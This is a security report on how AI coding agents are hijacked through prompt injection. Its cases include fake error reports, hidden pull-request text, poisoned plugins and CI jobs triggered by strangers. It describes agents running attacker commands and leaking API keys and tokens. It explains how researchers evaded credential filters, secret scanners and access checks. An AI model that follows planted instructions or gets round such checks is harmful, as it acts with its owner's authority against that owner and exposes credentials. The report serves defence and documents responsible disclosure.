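# Prompt injection, cost attacks and credential handling in AI coding agents

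## How a coding agent reads, acts, authenticates and runs up costs

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates this kind of product to 2024. Earlier tools completed lines of code as a programmer typed, or answered questions in a chat window, and a person decided what to do with the text. An agent carries out its own suggestions by installing packages, editing files and running tests, often for many steps without a pause. Along the way, it reads a lot of material that its owner did not write.

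Anyone who can get text in front of a coding agent can try to slip an instruction into that text, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, it acts with its owner's credentials (the passwords, API keys, access tokens and certificates that prove identity or grant access). The owner also pays for the work, because model providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

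### One bug fix, request by request

Suppose a stranger reports a bug in an open-source project by filing an issue, an entry in the project's public list of problems. A developer on the project asks the agent on her laptop to fix the bug. The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open the issue or anything else itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

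*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness assembles a context, meaning all the text the model receives for one call, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as run a command or fetch a page. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the call and its output (the tool return) to the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

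The first context is long even without the developer's one sentence. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools, and usually one or more rule files. These are text files of project conventions and instructions, with names such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. The context may also list skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, only a skill's description loads at first, and the full text loads when the agent uses it. Some tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anyone can write an MCP server, the program that provides those tools or data, and developers often download skills and rule files from people they do not know.

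From there the repair might take five requests to the model:

| Request | What the harness adds to the context | Who wrote it | Authority used to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, tool definitions, rule files, the developer's request | The vendor, the toolmakers, people who can change the project's files, the developer | The developer's account on the laptop |
| 2 | The issue and the comments under it | The stranger and anyone who replied | The developer's login at the code-hosting service |
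| 3 | The source file that seems to hold the bug | Past contributors to the project | The developer's account on the laptop |
| 4 | Confirmation of an edit to that file | The harness | The same account, now used to change a file |
| 5 | The output of the tests | The project's code and the packages it depends on | The same account, now used to run that code |

After the fifth request, the model replies with a short summary and the loop stops. The developer supplied only part of one row, but the agent acts with her authority in every row. The test run executes other people's code with her rights. Test runs did this long before agents existed, but with an agent, whatever the code prints becomes input to a model that can then act on it.

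The developer's employer holds the account with the model provider, so it pays for all five requests, while the stranger pays nothing, however long the issue is. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* traces a comparable repair, also in five requests, and describes a typical turn as tens of thousands of input tokens and a few hundred output tokens. Each output token costs roughly five times as much as an input token, and the model's hidden reasoning counts as output. The harness sends the whole conversation with every request, so the account holder pays for the same tool return many times over, though text the server has just processed costs a tenth of the normal input price when it is sent again. How fast these charges grow matters a good deal to an attacker.

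The effect of wasted tokens depends on the contract. Organisations that use Anthropic's developer platform or reach the model through a cloud provider pay per token, so waste raises their bill. Under Anthropic's team subscriptions, each member has an allowance that refills on five-hour and weekly cycles, and an administrator can permit paid use beyond it. Wasted tokens may use up that allowance and leave the developer waiting for an afternoon. Anthropic puts average spending across its enterprise customers at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30.

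### Why the agent can do what its user can do

An operating system mostly decides what a program may do by looking at which user started it. The developer starts the harness from her own terminal, so it has her rights, as her text editor does. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent on a laptop gets no account of its own. It can reach any server her machine can reach and open any file she can open, including the keys to the live system if she keeps them in a project folder. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code can run any command the user could run. Much of the agent's usefulness depends on this access, because an agent that cannot start the build or query the test database cannot check its own repair.

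Vendors limit the inherited access, but these limits have gaps. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer approves edits and most commands, but Anthropic notes that a built-in set of read-only commands, including the one that prints a file's contents, runs without approval. An approved shell command can write anywhere the developer's account can, unless she has turned on a sandbox, which enforces limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach. Manual mode is no longer the usual default. In current versions, a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. Codex has its own sandbox, but Bolin states that it covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own restrictions.

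An agent running on a laptop usually inherits the developer's credentials, but other set-ups can avoid this. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the developer's GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works. A proxy outside that machine adds the credential to the agent's requests, an arrangement this report calls a credential broker. Agents also run in continuous integration (CI) pipelines, which are automated jobs that build, test or review code when something happens in a repository. There the agent typically works with credentials that the project has stored for the pipeline. A stranger may be able to trigger the job, and there may be nobody at a keyboard to refuse a request.

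### No firm line between instructions and data

All of this matters more because the model cannot reliably distinguish the issue, which it should only read, from the developer's request, which it should obey. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing language models with databases. For decades attackers have typed fragments of SQL, the language of database commands, into web forms in the hope that the database would execute them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

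The context does carry role labels, which Bolin lists in descending order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Training can teach a model to give more weight to the higher roles, but unlike the database's rule, this learned preference can fail on a phrasing that nobody tried in training. The labels also don't reliably show who wrote the text, because Codex gives the user role both to the request that the developer types and to standing instructions that it gathers from several sources. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify the same problem in coding tools, which combine developer prompts, workspace files and live outside data into a single token stream.

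David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. He is right to hedge, because his argument depends on how current models work. Only measurement can show how rare training can make successful injections.

Security researchers distinguish two forms of the attack by where the instruction enters. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it into the agent's input channel. This is a threat mainly when people share an agent that has more rights than they do, since a developer working alone on her laptop could run the commands herself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches across a company. An insider with no administrative rights asks it to apply a patch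 and clear the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow both.

Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters most for coding agents. Someone other than the user places an instruction in content the agent will read during its work, such as an issue filed by a stranger, a rule file, a web page or a tool description. The attacker needs no access to the agent.

Greshake and colleagues (2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection early on, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The researchers built mock applications on GPT-4 with tools for search and email, and tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions hidden in a page's source steered the chatbot, usually for the rest of the conversation. Prompts that Bing Chat's filter blocked when a user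 typed them got through when they were in the page.

Their test on code shows how much less an attack could do when GitHub Copilot was only a completion tool. They put instructions in a comment inside a software package and checked whether Copilot would change its suggestions. It sometimes did, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs. Even a successful attack produced only a bad suggestion, which a programmer might reject. When Liu and colleagues planted instructions in rule files for the agent versions of Copilot and Cursor, the tools executed commands, including ones that searched the disk for cloud credentials, created new user accounts and scheduled jobs to keep access open.

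### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the operating-system designer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

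Every line of the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the fault to the program having authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who had licensed it, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. A coding agent closely fits this description because it has the authority of the developer who started it and unintentionally takes direction from whoever wrote the issue.

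In one respect, the agent is harder to fix than the compiler. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, and neither would grant access to the other file. This works because the compiler's code determines where it uses each capability. An agent decides how to use each permission based on the same context that the attacker has written into. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason and recommends using ordinary, rule-following software around the model to constrain what it can do. He argues that designers should assume an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

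A misled agent is also hard to detect afterwards. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log records each action under the agent's own identity, so every entry looks legitimate.

### Three harms from one instruction

If the model follows an instruction in the stranger's issue, the harm depends on the instruction. Three kinds of harm recur in the rest of this report.

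The agent may take an unwanted action, such as weakening a check in the code, changing its own settings or publishing something under the developer's name. It may leak credentials by reading a key from a file the developer can open and sending it to an address the attacker controls. The attacker can then use the key from anywhere, even after the session ends, until someone revokes it. The agent may also do too much work. An attack meant to make the victim pay for computing work is called denial of wallet. In all three cases, the attacker writes text, the harness fetches it with the developer's login, and the model turns it into tool calls.

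An attack that inflates the bill differs from the other two because it needs no forbidden action. The agent is allowed to read the project's files, run its tests and ask the model to think again, and each step looks like careful work. A permission prompt or a classifier that examines one action at a time is unlikely to flag any of them, and no secret has to leave the machine. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that an attacker could slow a model down just by instructing it to do something time-consuming in the background, whereas earlier attacks of this type had needed specially optimised inputs. They thought of the service as the likely victim, but when agents run for hours on a customer's account, the customer is at least as exposed.

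An agent can also run up costs without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a small fault in how several agents hand work to one another that makes them repeatedly replan, multiplying their tool calls until the system strains. To the account holder, this looks much like an attack. In either case, a control that only checks whether each action is permitted will let the spending continue. Stopping it requires a control that keeps a running total of the actions.

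## Tracing how untrusted text reaches a developer's agent

All of these harms begin with text that someone other than the developer wrote, so securing an agent starts with listing the places such text can come from. The simplest way to make the list is to follow one working session and note what the harness loads before the developer types anything, what the agent fetches to do the task, and what its commands print.

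Each entry should record who can write to the channel, when the text enters the context, and whether a human sees it first. "Who can write" means anyone who is able to, which is often a larger group than those who normally do. An error-monitoring service normally receives reports from the company's own website, but if anybody on the internet can send it one, the entry should read "anybody". Recording when the text enters the context shows whether an attacker has to wait for a particular request from the developer. Human review helps only if the reviewer sees the same text that the model receives, which is not always the case.

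### What loads when the session starts

Anyone who can change a project's files can edit its rule files. Outsiders can do so too if a developer accepts their pull request (a proposed change to the code). An instruction planted in a rule file reaches the model in every session, whatever the developer asks for. Reviewers can read these files, but they scrutinize a paragraph of project conventions less than a change to the login code.

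Settings files often sit in the same folders and can be more dangerous, because some contain commands that the harness runs at start-up without involving the model. Heaton cites a worm that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, traced through more than 400 packages on npm, where JavaScript programmers share reusable code. The worm stole cloud keys and deployment secrets from the machines it reached and left hooks that restarted it "whenever a developer opens a project or starts an AI coding session". Once a settings file with such hooks is in the shared repository, every colleague who downloads the code gets it too. Heaton advises reviewing changes to agent settings as carefully as changes to code.

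Tool descriptions come from whoever runs the MCP server. The developer usually approves a server once, based on its name and purpose, and may never read the descriptions that the model reads. If the server runs on someone else's machine, its operator can also change the descriptions after approval.

It can be hard to know who controls the text in a skill or plugin. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, summarises two earlier experiments by the same company. In one, the company published a malicious skill that spread and gave it control of more than 26,000 agents. The other concerned 925 skills, already in use on 134,000 agents, that hijackers took over by gaining control of the skills' repositories. These are AIR's own counts, and the company has an interest in alarming numbers because it sells scanning and a vetted marketplace for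 agent add-ons. Even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, they would show that the right entry under "who can write" is whoever controls the skill's repository today, who may not be the author whose reputation the developer checked.

### What the agent picks up as it works

The contents of a source file reach the agent when it opens the file, and the file's name reaches it when it lists the folder. In October 2025 the security company Tenable reproduced an injection in which the planted text was a file name, as described in its *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. An inventory of untrusted text that covers only file contents would miss this kind of injection.

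Dependencies, the outside packages that a project builds on, bring in text from their maintainers and from the maintainers of the packages they depend on. The agent reads this text in a package's documentation and code, and in whatever the package prints during installation or testing. Hardly anyone reads it before the agent does. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, counts package recommendations as untrusted content, along with skills, plugins and repository files. An agent that picks its own packages can bring in text from maintainers whom nobody on the team chose.

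Anyone can write a web page, and an agent may open one even if its developers never told it to browse. The security blog Embrace The Red tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and reported that many agents "really like following and clicking on links". According to its post *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, a search result or a harmless-looking link in a document could therefore bring an agent to an attacker's site.

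Work items include issues, pull requests, planning tickets and the comments on them. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually write one. People read work items in a browser, which displays a formatted version. Error reports and logs, by contrast, go straight from software to a monitoring service, and a developer may not learn of a report until she asks the agent to deal with it.

Most of this material reaches the model as tool returns, so a good way to check that the inventory is complete is to compare it with the list of connected tools. Anything a tool can fetch should have an entry. Published assessments of particular products also help. Adversa AI's *GitHub Copilot Agent Security Risks* scores each way that hostile input can reach Copilot. It gives user input four out of four because text can come in through the editor's chat, the command line, the web interface and MCP.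 It also lists automatically loaded configuration files among the main exposures.

### Agentjacking, from a fake error to a running command

Sentry collects error reports from running software. A website sends its reports using a Data Source Name (DSN), a credential that is commonly included in the JavaScript that every visitor's browser downloads. Sentry treats DSNs as public because someone who copies one can submit errors but cannot read the project's data. This was reasonable while only people read the reports, since the worst a stranger could do was clutter the list.

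Coding agents now read the list as well. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) demonstrated what follows from that and named the attack "agentjacking". The company broke into nothing and used only Sentry's public interfaces. The chain runs like this, with the places where someone could cut it:

| Step | What happens | What could cut the chain here |
|---|---|---|
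| 1 | A stranger copies the DSN from the website and sends a fake error report that contains an instruction | Sentry filters incoming reports |
| 2 | Sentry stores the fake report among the real ones | A developer reads new reports before any agent does |
| 3 | The developer asks her agent to fix the error, and the agent fetches the report | The connecting tool passes on only the error type, file and line number |
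| 4 | **Data becomes a command:** the model takes the instruction for repair advice and issues a tool call to run it | The model recognises the instruction as foreign and ignores it |
| 5 | The harness runs the command under the developer's account | The harness asks the developer first, or refuses commands that bring in outside code |
| 6 | The attacker's code can use whatever the developer can use | A sandbox blocks the network, and the laptop holds no production credentials |

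Up to step 4, every component does what its makers intended. Sentry accepts a report from someone with a valid DSN, and the agent fetches the report that its user asked about. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, nobody can distinguish the planted commands from Sentry's own repair guidance. A model that follows the real guidance will therefore tend to follow the fake. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it, which makes step 4 a poor place to stop the attack.

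Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing, and Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The filter has to recognise an instruction however the attacker words it, and it protects only Sentry's customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet called the problem an architectural flaw in Sentry. That seems too narrow, because any service that accepts text from the public and makes it available to an agent has the same problem. SC Media says a broader fix is hard because agents tend to treat untrusted output as commands.

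The cuts at steps 3, 5 and 6 look stronger because most of them don't require anyone to recognise an attack. But an agent that receives only the error type and line number loses the error message, which is often the best clue to the bug. A permission prompt at step 5 hinders the agent less, but it depends on the developer noticing something odd about a command that looks like an ordinary repair.

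Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs and saw more than 100 agents act on what it had injected. SC Media gives the second figure as AI assistants at more than 100 companies, one of them a Fortune 100 technology firm. The ratio of the two figures, about 4%, is not the attack's success rate, because many of the 2,388 organisations may never have let an agent read a Sentry report. The smaller figure is more worrying, because those agents were doing real work for companies.

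Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents and has released a tool against this attack, also describes agentjacking as invisible to every security control. This is plausible for conventional monitoring. The Next Web lists firewalls and endpoint detection software, which watches a machine for suspicious programs, among the defences that missed it. Both would have recorded a developer's own tool running a command under the developer's own account. But a sandbox without network access can limit the attack without detecting it.

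### Text that a reviewer would have missed

A careful team could have read the fake Sentry report, but in a demonstration that Mozilla's 0DIN security team published on 25 June 2026, the project contained nothing suspicious to find. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* explains that the attacker's repository contained only ordinary setup notes, with no malicious code or instructions. The developer downloads the project and asks Claude Code to get it running.

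A routine setup step later installs a package that is designed to fail. Open Source For You describes how the agent then reads the error text in the terminal and runs the suggested fix without waiting for permission. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) recounts that the fix fetches and runs code from outside the repository, giving the attacker remote control of the machine. By acting on the error text, the agent treats data as a command, two steps removed from anything the developer could have inspected.

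Programmers also paste fixes from error messages without much thought, so the agent's behaviour here is normal. An agent that gave up at every failed installation would be useless. But this persistence makes command output one of the easier channels to overlook, because the output feels like the agent's own work. In the inventory, the writers of this channel are the developers of every package the command touches. Scanning the repository won't help, but running an unfamiliar project for the first time in a disposable environment with no credentials will, because an attacker then gains control of very little.

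The Azure DevOps case shows that an agent can read text that a human reviewer cannot see. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and planning work, and Microsoft's official MCP server connects it to agents. On 21 July 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that a pull request's description could contain instructions that did not appear in the browser. *Invisible Ink* (2026), on the blog of the security company Secure.com, describes a small code change with a tidy description that no reviewer would question. The reviewer's agent received the full description, including the part she could not see.

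The agent then acted with the reviewer's permissions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) says the flaw could lead an agent into "accessing sensitive information using a developer's own permissions". *Invisible Ink* adds that the data could come from projects the agent had no legitimate reason to access. As with Hardy's compiler, the problem was combined authority, because the agent brought together the attacker's ability to write to one pull request and the reviewer's ability to read several projects.

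*Invisible Ink* also claims that Microsoft had built a guardrail and "forgot one door". If that is right, this gap is easier to close than the Sentry one, because ordinary code can remove any text the browser would not display before passing the rest to the model. Reviewers would then again have a chance to notice injected instructions. Filtering would not remove visible instructions, which a busy reviewer can skip but an agent will still read. Attacks through pull requests are even more serious when an agent runs on them automatically.

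### Adversa and GitHub on who is responsible for a web page

In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, the version of Copilot that runs in a terminal. The researchers asked the agent to read a web page while in autopilot mode, which lets it carry out steps without stopping to ask. The page contained instructions in a form that safety filters could not read. According to Heaton, the agent recovered the instructions and adopted them as its own plan. The contents of a file of production passwords and keys reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

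The result depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. Copilot's Auto setting chooses the model for the user, and Adversa complains that a user on that setting "does not choose, and does not see" which one she gets. Two developers with the same version of Copilot and the same settings could therefore face quite different risks.

Heaton reports that GitHub reviewed Adversa's findings and did not class them as a vulnerability. GitHub told the news site The Register that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

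GitHub has some reason not to accept every successful injection as a vulnerability. Its glossary describes permission prompts as "a key safety mechanism for local agentic execution", and a user who turns on autopilot gives that mechanism up. There was also no faulty line of code to correct, since the agent used only the access it inherits from its user. Accepting every successful injection as a vulnerability would commit GitHub to fixing something that nobody currently knows how to fix completely.

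But the user's choice covers less than GitHub's answer suggests. Someone who asks an agent to summarize a page has agreed to let it read the page, but not to send her production keys to the page's author. Agents also follow links that nobody asked them to follow, so the user may not have chosen the page at all. And under Auto, GitHub makes the one choice that separated the safe outcome from the unsafe one in Adversa's test. GitHub itself, in describing its security principles for agents, lists as a main concern that someone may trick an agent into sending repository data to an unintended website, as happened in Adversa's test.

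The disagreement is partly about the word "vulnerability", which to a vendor's security team means a defect that the vendor undertakes to repair. GitHub's bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting such defects, covers Copilot CLI, so the refusal concerned this kind of failure rather than the product as a whole. No fixed version is coming, which leaves the risk to whoever is securing the agent. Heaton suggests selecting the model by hand, keeping production credentials off developers' machines, and turning the confirmation prompts back on before the agent reads anything unfamiliar. Removing the credentials is the most dependable of these, because it works whichever model answers and whether or not the developer is paying attention.

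### Flaws that an update can close

Coding agents also have ordinary software bugs, and press reports often describe both these bugs and prompt injection as hijacked agents. Plugin4Shell, which AIR Security disclosed on 17 September 2026, is an ordinary bug.

Pinning is the usual protection against a plugin whose owner later turns malicious. Git, which stores a project's history, gives every saved state of the code a fingerprint called a commit hash. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash of that version, and the agent is then supposed to install only that version. AIR Security found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the recorded version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code, which ran with the developer's full access while the marketplace's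 record still looked correct.

This worked without a model misreading anything and, if automatic updates were on, without the developer clicking anything. Teams that reviewed and pinned every plugin were also exposed.

The fix is a check in the harness that compares what it received with what it requested. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the first safe versions. As of 21 September, Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem for their users because the agent interprets the pin. Teams using an unpatched agent can remove the plugins or turn off automatic plugin updates, which closes the attack route that requires no click.

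Another ordinary flaw, in Copilot CLI, let a specially prepared folder inside a project make Git run an attacker's commands without the user's approval. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033*, it affected versions before 1.0.43, so here too a developer can check her version number to see whether she is affected. The same applies to security holes in the browser engines that many code editors embed, which the editor's maker fixes by shipping a newer engine.

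Software bugs and prompt injections need different remedies. Once a vendor correctly adds a missing check, it blocks that attack every time. There is no equivalent fix for a model that mistakes an error report for advice. A newer model may be fooled less often, as the differences among the models in Adversa's test suggest, but an owner can't tell from a version number that the risk is gone. An owner needs to install updates promptly to fix the bugs, and to limit what the agent can reach if an injection misleads it.

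The two also overlap in one place. Fixing Plugin4Shell guarantees that the reviewed version of a plugin is the one that runs, but not that the reviewer noticed a harmful sentence in the plugin's instructions.

### An inventory for a small web project

Suppose two developers maintain a booking site for a chain of climbing gyms. The code is public on GitHub and uses a few dozen npm packages. Sentry collects the site's errors, and an MCP server gives the agent access to them. One of the developers has installed a skill for changing the database, and the agent can search the web. Their inventory might look like this:

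| Input | Who can write it | When it enters the context | Does a person see it first? | What the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule files | The two developers, and anyone whose pull request they accept | Start of every session | Yes, in review | Both developers approve any change |
| Agent settings files | The same people, and any malware on either laptop | The harness acts on them at start-up | Only if someone checks for changes | Treat as code, and check after any infection |
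| Tool descriptions | The operator of the MCP server | When the tools load | Rarely | Connect only Sentry's own server, and read its descriptions once |
| The database skill | Whoever controls its repository now | Description at the start, the rest on use | Only at installation | Keep a reviewed copy in the project and update it by hand |
| Source files and file names | Everyone who has contributed | When the agent lists or opens them | Yes, in review | Accept |
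| Package code and documentation | Maintainers of every package, direct or indirect | When the agent reads them | Almost never | A developer approves each new package |
| Output of installs and tests | The same maintainers, and the project's contributors | After each command | It scrolls past | Ask before running any command that the output suggests |
| Issues and pull requests | Anyone with a GitHub account | When the agent opens them | Yes, but as the browser displays them | Restate the bug in the developer's own words |
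| Sentry error reports | Anyone who copies the DSN from the site | When a developer asks for a fix | Usually not | Pass on only the error type, file and line |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone | When the agent searches or follows a link | No | Browse in a separate session with no credentials and no shell |

The Sentry reports, the web pages, and the packages and their output deserve attention first, because a stranger can write them and nobody reads them before the agent does. Issues come close behind, because the agent may receive text that the developers don't see in the browser. The rule files are less urgent. They load every time, but on this project an outsider can change them only with a developer's consent.

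Restating every bug by hand takes time, and a team with two hundred open issues will not do it for long. The team might instead let the agent read issues in a session that can edit files but cannot run commands or use the network, and have a developer check the edits before anything runs.

The developers can also test the table by putting a harmless, unusual phrase into each channel, including the parts of an issue that the browser hides. They then give the agent a few ordinary tasks and search the session's record for the phrases. If a phrase arrives by a route the table does not list, they add a row for that route. They should repeat the test whenever somebody connects a new tool, since each connection adds people who can write text that reaches the agent.

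## Checking agents that run automatically on repositories

The inventory for the gym's booking site covers only sessions that a developer starts. Many projects also run an agent automatically in a CI pipeline to label new issues, review pull requests or look for duplicate bug reports. A stranger who opens an issue on such a project starts the agent and writes the text it reads, with nobody watching. The job may also hold credentials that can change the project's code or publish a new version to its users.

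### Which events give a job access to secrets

GitHub runs these jobs through GitHub Actions. A project's workflow files list the events that start a job and the steps it follows. The job runs on a runner, usually a virtual machine that exists only for that job. According to Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers studied agents in this setting, a runner may receive the project's files, cloud credentials, package-publishing credentials, keys for outside services, and the GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary credential for acting on the project.

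GitHub uses the word "secrets" for the credentials that a project stores for its jobs. Whether a stranger can start a job that has access to them depends on the event:

| Event | Who can cause it on a public project | Can the job use stored secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork (a copy of the project under another account) | Anyone | No, by default |
| `pull_request`, from inside the project | People with write access | Yes |
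| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Yes |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | Anyone | Yes |
| A schedule | Nobody, since it runs by the clock | Yes |

GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that test pull requests from forks, because those jobs run a stranger's code, which could print any secrets the job holds. In a post that appears as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan warns that some projects give up this protection by using `pull_request_target`. An issue contains no code to run, so a job started by an issue gets its secrets as usual. That was reasonable while jobs followed fixed scripts, because a well-written script never treats an issue's text as instructions, but an agent might.

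Some vendors add their own check on who can start an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in a workflow, by default starts only for users with write access to the project. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a way around this check. The check let through every GitHub App, a registered program that acts on GitHub under its own name, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can create an App and use it to open issues on public projects where it isn't installed. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

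Projects can also turn the check off. Anthropic's example of an issue-sorting job did this, and many projects copied it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and said to use it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK argues that even a labelling job has too much access. Its permission to write to issues lets it edit or delete other people's issues, and it needs an API key for the model. The action also previously posted a summary of its work on a public page, where an attacker could read anything the agent had put into it.

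An attacker who has stolen the labelling job's credential can use its right to edit issues to attack a more powerful agent. When a trusted developer opens an issue that starts that agent, the attacker can edit the issue before the agent reads it, and the agent then receives the attacker's words under the developer's name. Anthropic's action now ignores edits made after the triggering event, but before that change, checking who had started a job did not show who had written its input.

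### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 Guan published an attack he calls "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. He found it first in Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's action for checking pull requests. He then tested two other products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. All three leaked credentials, and the attacker needed no server because GitHub itself carried them out:

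| Product | Outside text it read | What started it | Credentials exposed | How they got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Opening the pull request | The Anthropic API key and the GITHUB_TOKEN | A comment that presented them as a security finding, and the job's log |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Opening or commenting on the issue | The Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
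| GitHub's Copilot Agent | An issue's text, including a part the browser hides | A developer assigning the issue to Copilot | The GITHUB_TOKEN and three other GitHub and Copilot credentials | A file in the pull request that Copilot opened |

Copilot is the most instructive of the three because GitHub had put three protections around the model. A filter removed sensitive values from the environment of the agent's shell commands, a scanner checked each commit for credentials before it left the machine, and a firewall allowed connections only to approved addresses. Guan got past all three. The filter covered the shell, but other processes on the machine kept the credentials, and the shell could inspect those processes. The scanner looks for known patterns, so it missed encoded credentials. The firewall has to allow connections to GitHub because the agent delivers its code there.

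Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code's action. Anthropic had isolated the shell tool and stripped credentials from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could still reach the API key. Slightly changing the key's form was then enough to evade GitHub's scanner and keep the model from refusing to reveal the key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

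The vendors' responses to Guan left most of the agents' access in place. Anthropic rated his finding 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, and paid him $100. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", blocked the one command he had used, and added warnings to the documentation. Guan says another command reaches the same information. Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, added guardrail text to the agent's standing instructions without changing its tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed from Copilot's code that the filter was meant to prevent this kind of attack, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation.

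Neither the scores nor the payments are much of a guide to how safe a product is now. Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus, for flaws it rated 7.8, lower than Guan's. A better guide is whether the vendor removed a tool or credential or only blocked one way of misusing it. SecurityWeek notes that Guan had not tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so his view that the attack still works in principle is based on how much access remains.

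Projects also differ in how exposed they are to the three attacks. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so the attack on Claude Code Security Review works only if the project has turned off this protection or the attacker already has access. The Gemini attack uses issues, which this default doesn't cover. Copilot starts only when a developer assigns it the issue, but the developer sees only the harmless part of the text.

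Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, on a copy of a large documentation project, someone filed an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature. The agent opened a pull request that would have added a hidden script to the documentation pages to steal visitors' login sessions. A maintainer or an automated merge still had to accept the change. Microsoft thinks the person responsible was using the copy to rehearse.

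### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories and default configurations, so the vendors could not blame a customer's setup, as they often can. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a common pattern in which one part of the harness marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark to do something more powerful than the first part checked for.

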